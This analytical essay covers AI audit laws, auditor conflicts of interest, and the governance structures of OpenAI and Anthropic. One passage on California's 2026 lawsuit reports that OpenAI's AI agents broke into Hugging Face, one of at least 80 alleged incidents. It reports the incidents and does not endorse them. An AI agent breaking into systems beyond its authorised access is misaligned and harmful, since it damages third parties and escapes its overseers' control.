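New York City has required a kind of AI audit since 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias each year, publish a summary, and notify applicants. The main calculation is simple:

impact ratio = selection rate for one group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group

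If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The city doesn't set a minimum ratio, and the law doesn't require anyone to act on a low one, for example by no longer using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. They may have missed some pages, but an applicant would probably have missed them too.

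The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that largely replace human judgement or weigh heavily in the decision. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. An employer whose recruiters glance at the software's ranking before rejecting people can argue that the software needs no audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt.

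A founder who assumed that most large employers in New York City would need a yearly audit would have badly overestimated demand. Illinois's thresholds are harder to dispute because they depend on computing power and revenue rather than how people use a tool. But even where the duty is clear, the quality problem remains, because an audit firm in New York can do the arithmetic correctly for an employer that changes nothing.

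### Selling advice to the company you audit

A firm that audits companies knows how to pass an audit, so it is well placed to sell advice on passing one. The best-known warning comes from accounting, where the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million in 2000 to audit its accounts and $27 million for other work. Andersen also earned $5.7 million for advice on partnerships that helped Enron conceal losses and debt. Auditors who objected would have been criticising their colleagues' work and risking a valuable client.

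Enron collapsed in December 2001. In 2002 a jury convicted its auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice because staff had destroyed documents. The firm had almost completely shut down by the time the Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005. The case doesn't prove that consulting fees caused the bad audits, since the audit fees alone, at $25 million a year, gave Andersen a strong reason to keep Enron happy.

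Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It bars an accounting firm from providing certain services to a listed company it audits, including bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuing assets and running the internal audit. The audited company still pays the firm for the audit, and can buy tax advice from it if the company's audit committee approves. The firm can also sell the banned services to companies it doesn't audit.

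California has adopted part of this approach for AI. Under AB 1405, an auditor can't assess a system, process or control that it materially designed or operated for the client. People who worked on the subject of the audit for the client in the previous 12 months can't take part. Auditors can't negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version would have kept them from taking one for a year afterwards, but lawmakers dropped that rule. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead.

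Illinois forbids auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, but it doesn't expressly ban auditors from selling advice to developers. A consultancy might try to write a developer's safety framework one year and certify compliance with it the next. The law's reference to generally accepted auditing standards may rule this out, and the auditor would have to disclose the conflict, but an express ban would be safer.

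Defenders of combined firms say advisers know their clients better. Someone who helped design an incident procedure knows which step staff are likely to skip, whereas a new auditor may spend weeks learning how the company works. William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz (2004) found some support for this among companies that later had to correct their accounts. Companies that paid their auditors more for tax services had fewer corrections, which fits the idea that tax work teaches auditors something useful. Fees for designing financial systems or running internal audits had no consistent link with corrections, although the law banned both services. Companies that paid more for other, unspecified services had more corrections.

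The study can't establish cause, because careful companies may buy more tax advice, but it suggests that a blanket ban on advice would deprive auditors of some useful knowledge. AI auditors could get much of that knowledge without the conflict of interest by interviewing the consultancy and reading its working papers. For a new firm, the simplest rule is to advise some clients and audit others, even though each client would bring in more revenue if it bought both services.

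### Campaigning for a law that brings in customers

In 2024 Dan Hendrycks ran the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most capable AI models. It would have required their developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Hendrycks had also helped found Gray Swan, which launched publicly that summer with tools for testing AI systems. Critics, including the news site Pirate Wires, pointed out that his company could profit from the bill he was promoting.

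Hendrycks gave up his shares. He told TechCrunch he did it "to send a clear signal" and challenged the billionaire investors who opposed SB 1047 to do the same if they wanted to show their motives were pure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Hendrycks had a real conflict of interest, but money is a poor explanation for his support, because he had worked on AI safety for years before Gray Swan existed. Giving up his shares removed his direct stake in the company, though it would have been more convincing if he had done it before anyone complained. His challenge to investors in AI developers was also fair as far as it went, because they stood to lose far more from regulation than Gray Swan stood to gain. But their conflict doesn't excuse his, and legislators needed to know about both.

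The same problem will return with every audit law, because the people who best understand AI audits tend to work for organisations that could sell them. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as well as AIUC. If legislators excluded all such experts, they would get advice only from the companies facing the audits and from people who have never examined a frontier model.

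Legislators could instead ask whether an organisation would support the same law if government inspectors did the audits. An organisation that backs audits only when private firms conduct them may have a good reason, such as doubts about the government's expertise, but it should have to explain it. The organisation could also promise not to sell audits under the law for its first few years. Where qualified auditors are scarce, though, the public might lose a good auditor just so the organisation can avoid looking greedy.

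The choice of which risks to evaluate deserves the same suspicion. Kalkar and colleagues criticise current laws for focusing on frontier companies and catastrophes, and want IVOs to examine how ordinary organisations use AI too. They have a good case, since a hiring tool can harm people without causing a catastrophe. But their proposal would also give evaluators many more customers, and a firm founded to prevent catastrophes could end up spending nearly all its time on hiring tools and chatbots.

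### Governance work that nobody will pay for

Marius Hobbhahn thinks most governance work belongs in nonprofits, with some room for consultancies. The conflicts over audit laws support that division. Companies will pay for help complying with a rule, but they have little reason to pay someone to show that the rule is too weak. If a consultancy published such an argument, some clients would object to funding a campaign that would make their own work harder.

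When a consultancy uses its profits to fund independent policy research, paid work can still take staff time away from the research, as it can in a firm that sells products. Clients most want to hire the people who understand a new law well enough to criticise it. A separate nonprofit with its own staff and donors could keep those people on the research, provided it didn't also depend on the consultancy for its budget.

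## Whether legal structures can protect a mission

Founders who fear that money will change their organisation can write its purpose into the rules about who controls it and who profits. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried the most ambitious versions of this, and both changed their rules as they grew.

### Four protective devices

Under nonprofit control, a charity appoints a company's directors and can replace them. The charity's own directors must serve its stated purpose, so they can make the company give up profit for that purpose.

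A profit cap limits what an investor can take out of the company:

payout = min(S, k × I)

Here S is what the investor's share would otherwise be worth, I is the amount invested and k is the cap. An investor who put in $10 million under a cap of 100 could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the charity. The cap is meant to make investors push less hard for growth once they can't gain from it.

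In Delaware, where American startups typically incorporate, the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance shareholders' returns, the company's public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Delaware law protects almost any informed balance that disinterested directors strike, so they can usually favour the mission but seldom have to.

A mission trust holds a special share that lets its trustees elect some of a company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a trust with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls it a "purpose trust", which serves an aim instead of particular people. Unlike an ordinary trust, a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees neglect them.

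| Device | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | The charity's directors and the state attorney general | The charity's directors, unless the attorney general or a court stops them |
| Profit cap | The charity that would receive the excess | The charity and the company, by a new agreement with investors |
| PBC status | Shareholders with a large enough stake | The board together with a majority of shareholder votes |
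| Mission trust | The trustees | Whoever the trust agreement and the company's charter name |

Delaware lets shareholders sue to enforce a PBC's duty if they hold at least 2% of its shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough if that is less than 2%. Listing the shares therefore gives many more people the power to enforce the duty, although most of them will have bought the shares to make money. Members of the public can't enforce it.

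Trustees can also go wrong. SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* compares OpenAI with the chocolate maker Hershey, which a charitable trust controls. In 2002 Hershey's trustees tried to sell the company, but gave up after Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop them.

### OpenAI's capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Its early supporters pledged $1 billion in donations. Training large models turned out to cost far more than donors were likely to give, so in March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

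On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. No investor could outvote the board, and Microsoft had no seat on it. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Five days later Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

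### Weiss's argument about informal power

The legal scholar Gad Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), argues that legal structures like these are fragile because they allocate only formal power, such as board seats and vetoes. A startup also depends on money, computing power and skilled people, and whoever supplies these can influence it without a vote. Even directors who care only about the public may give in if the company would otherwise fail.

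The events of 2023 fit this argument closely. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned its decision. It gave way because the staff could have moved to Microsoft, leaving the board in charge of an almost empty company.

The staff may have had reasons other than money, though. Many admired Altman, and the board barely explained why it had dismissed him. This fits Weiss's second argument, that independent directors may have fewer conflicts of interest than founders but know less about the business, and that good intentions don't make them competent. A board that had prepared its evidence and talked to senior staff beforehand might have kept more of the staff's support.

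The dismissal was also a poor test of whether a board can put safety before profit. According to OpenAI's summary, a law firm it later hired to review the dismissal concluded that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The episode shows that a board with full legal control can be unable to remove a popular chief executive, but not what would happen if a board ordered a delay to a dangerous model with the safety staff's support.

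Weiss also doubts that profit caps work. Large technology companies often invest to get early access to a product or to sell computing power, and a cap on their shares limits neither benefit. A cap may also discourage safety spending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investor's shares are worth $900 million under a $1 billion cap, and the company considers delaying a model to make it safer. The investor sees an even chance that the shares will rise to $1.6 billion, because customers trust the safer product, or fall to $600 million, because a competitor gets ahead. Without the cap, the shares would be worth $1.1 billion on average after a delay, so the investor would support it. With the cap, the good outcome pays only $1 billion, so the average drops to $800 million and the investor opposes the delay.

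The arithmetic is right, but the capped investor would also oppose a rushed launch that offered the same odds. A cap makes investors prefer whatever is financially predictable, which is only sometimes the careful option.

Weiss thinks public benefit corporations (PBCs) are mostly unnecessary. Directors of an ordinary company can already spend money on safety by arguing that it protects the company's long-term value, and courts rarely second-guess them. The form doesn't reveal much about a company either, since Elon Musk's xAI also started as a benefit corporation. In a summary of an earlier version of the paper for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, Weiss suggested that such structures might be better understood as public relations.

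He adds that unusual structures can put off investors and employees, which is less of a problem for a famous company than for an ordinary startup. PBC status seems to have little of this effect, at least in AI safety, where Goodfire and Apollo Research have both attracted investors as PBCs.

### The 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI announced plans to replace the capped-profit structure in late 2024. According to Weiss, a group that included three Nobel laureates asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware in April 2025 to block the change. The group feared that the nonprofit would lose control of the company and that the caps would disappear. OpenAI said in May that the nonprofit would keep control, and the attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead in October.

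The company became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of it, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors the remaining 47%. Those percentages have presumably fallen, because OpenAI raised another $122 billion in March 2026. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, although almost all the same people sat on both boards at the start. OpenAI also agreed that the directors would consider only the mission on questions of safety and security.

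The caps did disappear. Whether this made the nonprofit richer depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose capped investors could have taken at most C in total, and the company ends up worth V. Ignoring other claims on the company, the nonprofit would have received V − C under the old system, and it receives 0.26V under the new one. The old system pays more once

V − C > 0.26V, or V > C ÷ 0.74

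If C were $1 trillion, the nonprofit would be better off under the new system up to a value of about $1.35 trillion. At $10 trillion, it would receive $2.6 trillion instead of $9 trillion, though the Foundation also holds a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would narrow the gap. The nonprofit gained in ordinary outcomes but gave up most of its claim on the extreme outcome the cap was mainly meant for, in which AI takes over much of the economy.

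The attorneys general could have gone to court, and this probably influenced OpenAI's decision to drop the part of its plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. But if Microsoft and the staff could defeat the nonprofit's board in 2023, the nonprofit's legal right to appoint directors may give it less control than it appears to.

### What the courts have and haven't decided about OpenAI

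Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, alleging that they had in effect stolen a charity. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he wanted the defendants to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman to lose their posts, and the restructuring to be undone. OpenAI replied that its mission hadn't changed, that Musk's donations came with no promise that it would remain a nonprofit, and that he was trying to damage a competitor.

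In May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late. California allows three years for claims about a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the case, and Musk said he would appeal. The jury did not consider whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the mission, so the verdict does not settle that question. In testimony that bears on it, two law professors said they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit company and that it had created about $200 billion in value for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

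California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026. He alleges that they misled the public and endangered it by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He says the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was one of at least 80 incidents and resulted from a culture that put growth before safety. OpenAI doesn't dispute that its agents broke in, but says that every major AI company faces the same problem and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has tested Bonta's allegations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

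Bonta relies on public nuisance and unfair competition laws, which would apply to any company, so he doesn't need to prove that a charity abandoned its purpose. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the risky practices. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000, so the orders and forfeited profits would matter far more.

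### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its declared purpose as a public benefit corporation is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. It set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep to that purpose as it took on investors. At first the trustees could choose one of the five directors, and their share was to rise to a majority as time passed or the company raised more money. They also receive advance notice of certain major decisions.

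In 2024 the trust chose its first director, Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent. By October 2026 three of the trust's four seats on the seven-person board belonged to Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth was vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the chief executive broke ties under the rules then in force. With three directors on each side, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have had the deciding vote in a dispute with the trust's appointees.

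None of the three made a career in AI safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, describes the trust as a good governance body, not a safety body. Experienced directors may resist a forceful chief executive better than researchers would, but they will depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them when a model is dangerous.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. The first draft of its prospectus left control with the trust, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). A later draft added a single share for the seven founders that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The share expires after a transition period if fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust.

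The trust's majority is also weaker than it looks. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that the trust elects three of the seven directors, and the other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must agree. To dismiss Amodei, the trustees would need all four of their directors to vote for it, including the one the founders' committee had approved.

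Critics have long suspected that shareholders could overrule the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticised Anthropic before the listing for not publishing the details. Loops found nothing in the company's charter that would let shareholders overrule the trust without its consent, and concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which isn't public. After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Trustees who know this is possible may avoid opposing them, even if it never happens.

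Amazon and Google also have the kind of informal power over Anthropic that Weiss describes. Each owns more than $100 billion of Anthropic, mostly in non-voting shares. Anthropic has also promised to spend $110 billion on Amazon's computing services and $111 billion on Google's, whether it uses them or not. It therefore has reason to care what both companies think, even if neither has a board seat.

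### The pause pledge and the call to slow down

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The pledge was in a company policy, not the charter, so the board could change it without a shareholder vote. Trustees who disagreed could have tried persuasion or replaced their own directors.

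In September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. In an essay quoted in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), he wrote that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Critics conclude that commercial pressure overrode Anthropic's mission, since the company once promised to stop and now promises to stop if others do. Thezvi complains that the prospectus barely mentions existential risk and plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. The prospectus also presents using AI to build better AI as the core of the business. Of the steps Amodei proposed in September, admitting embedded evaluators was the only one Anthropic committed to without waiting for others.

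Anthropic's financial obligations support this reading. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is roughly 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic can meet those commitments only by growing a great deal, and a long pause would make that much harder.

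The company's defenders argue that one developer pausing alone wouldn't stop the technology. It would lose its customers, then its researchers, and finally its influence over governments and competitors, while less careful companies carried on. They say a safety-minded company at the frontier can show that precautions are affordable and can study the most capable models directly. Amodei also denies that safety and profit conflict as much as critics assume. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports his argument that businesses want models they can control and understand.

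There is also evidence for this view. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on embedded evaluators within days, though OpenAI's pilots fell short of that promise. Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon this year over military uses of its models, which a company that cared only about sales would have tried hard to avoid. Anthropic can also afford some independence. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before its listing brought in about $79 billion more. Its commitments due within a year come to $69.8 billion, which it could pay even if it earned nothing in that time.

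Both sides can accept nearly all of these facts. They disagree about whether Anthropic's example restrains its competitors more than its competition speeds them up, and nobody has measured either effect. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing models, and not to bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He attached no condition about competitors. A clearer test may come if a model fails its safety checks while another company is close behind, because Anthropic will then have to choose between that promise and the exception in its policy.

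### How far this applies to small safety firms

A firm that sells monitors or tests needs much less money than a frontier AI company. Irregular's $80 million round was large for the field, but Anthropic's commitments are more than 10,000 times that. A small firm can therefore grow more slowly, refuse an investor's terms or live on its revenue in a way that OpenAI never could. Its suppliers of computing power have little hold over it, but the frontier company that gives an evaluator access to models has a hold over it similar to Microsoft's over OpenAI.

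A frontier company's product creates the danger, so its directors may have to stop a launch to protect its mission, and a trust or charity can at least vote on that. A safety firm more often fails its mission by doing too little of the right work. If its engineers move to more profitable work one at a time, the board may never vote on the change. Legal devices are better at blocking a single decision than at preventing gradual change through many small ones. A small firm can still use them for decisions it can define in advance, such as whether to sell RL environments.

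Staff may have even more power in a small firm than they had at OpenAI. A company of 20 people can't survive losing 15 of them. An engineer with 0.5% of a firm that sells for $5 billion, about the price an OpenAI executive reportedly proposed for Goodfire, would receive $25 million before tax. A founder who wants to refuse such an offer has to persuade colleagues to give up their payouts too.

Small firms are also much easier to buy. Nobody can take over Anthropic while its founders hold 50.1% of the vote, but most safety startups will probably receive an offer if they do well. PBC status may be more useful in a sale than Weiss suggests. When directors of an ordinary company decide to sell control of it, Delaware's courts have required them to seek the best price for shareholders. A PBC's directors should be able to choose a lower bid from a buyer who would continue the safety work, though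 courts have hardly tested this. The protection ends with the sale, since the new owner can usually change the charter.

### Safeguards a founder could adopt

None of the following needs an unusual legal form. The evidence for most of them is limited, because few safety firms are old enough to have faced serious pressure.

1. The firm publishes a list of work it will refuse, and promises a public explanation and several months' notice before changing it. METR's refusal to take money from AI companies is a rule of this kind, and outsiders can easily understand it. Anthropic's pause pledge shows that a company can withdraw even a famous written promise, so the notice period matters as much as the list.
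2. Founders keep a majority of votes or board seats. This stops investors from ordering a change of direction, but not from refusing to fund the next round. It also leaves nobody able to stop the founders if they are the ones who drift.
3. A separate nonprofit holds one share, and the firm needs its consent to be sold, change its purpose or shorten the list of refused work. Weiss notes that ordinary charters and shareholder agreements can already grant vetoes. A veto suits one-off events such as a sale, but the nonprofit needs its own money and directors who don't work for the firm.
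4. Every contract gives the firm a right to publish its findings, with narrow exceptions for confidential material. METR's agreement with Anthropic shows that a large customer or host will sometimes accept this. A new firm with one customer will find it harder to insist.
5. The firm limits how much of its revenue comes from any one customer, perhaps to a quarter, and saves enough to cover a year's costs. Nobody appears to have tested this in AI safety. It makes refusing a customer less expensive, whereas a mission statement doesn't.
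6. Staff receive more of their pay as salary and less as shares, or get regular chances to sell a few shares, so that their wealth doesn't depend on a single deal. The firm may lose recruits to companies that offer more equity. Anthropic has tried something different, giving employees votes on certain matters largely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, but it is too early to judge the effect.
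7. Former employees may criticise the firm in public. OpenAI released most of its former staff from agreements not to criticise it in 2024, after the agreements became a scandal. This costs an honest firm very little and makes drift easier to notice.

Founders should adopt these rules before they take outside money, because afterwards they may need investors' consent. Legal 500 draws the same lesson from Anthropic, which created its founders' share before selling any stock to the public. The founders of the internet company Cloudflare tried to strengthen their control seven years after it went public and are now defending the attempt in a Delaware court.
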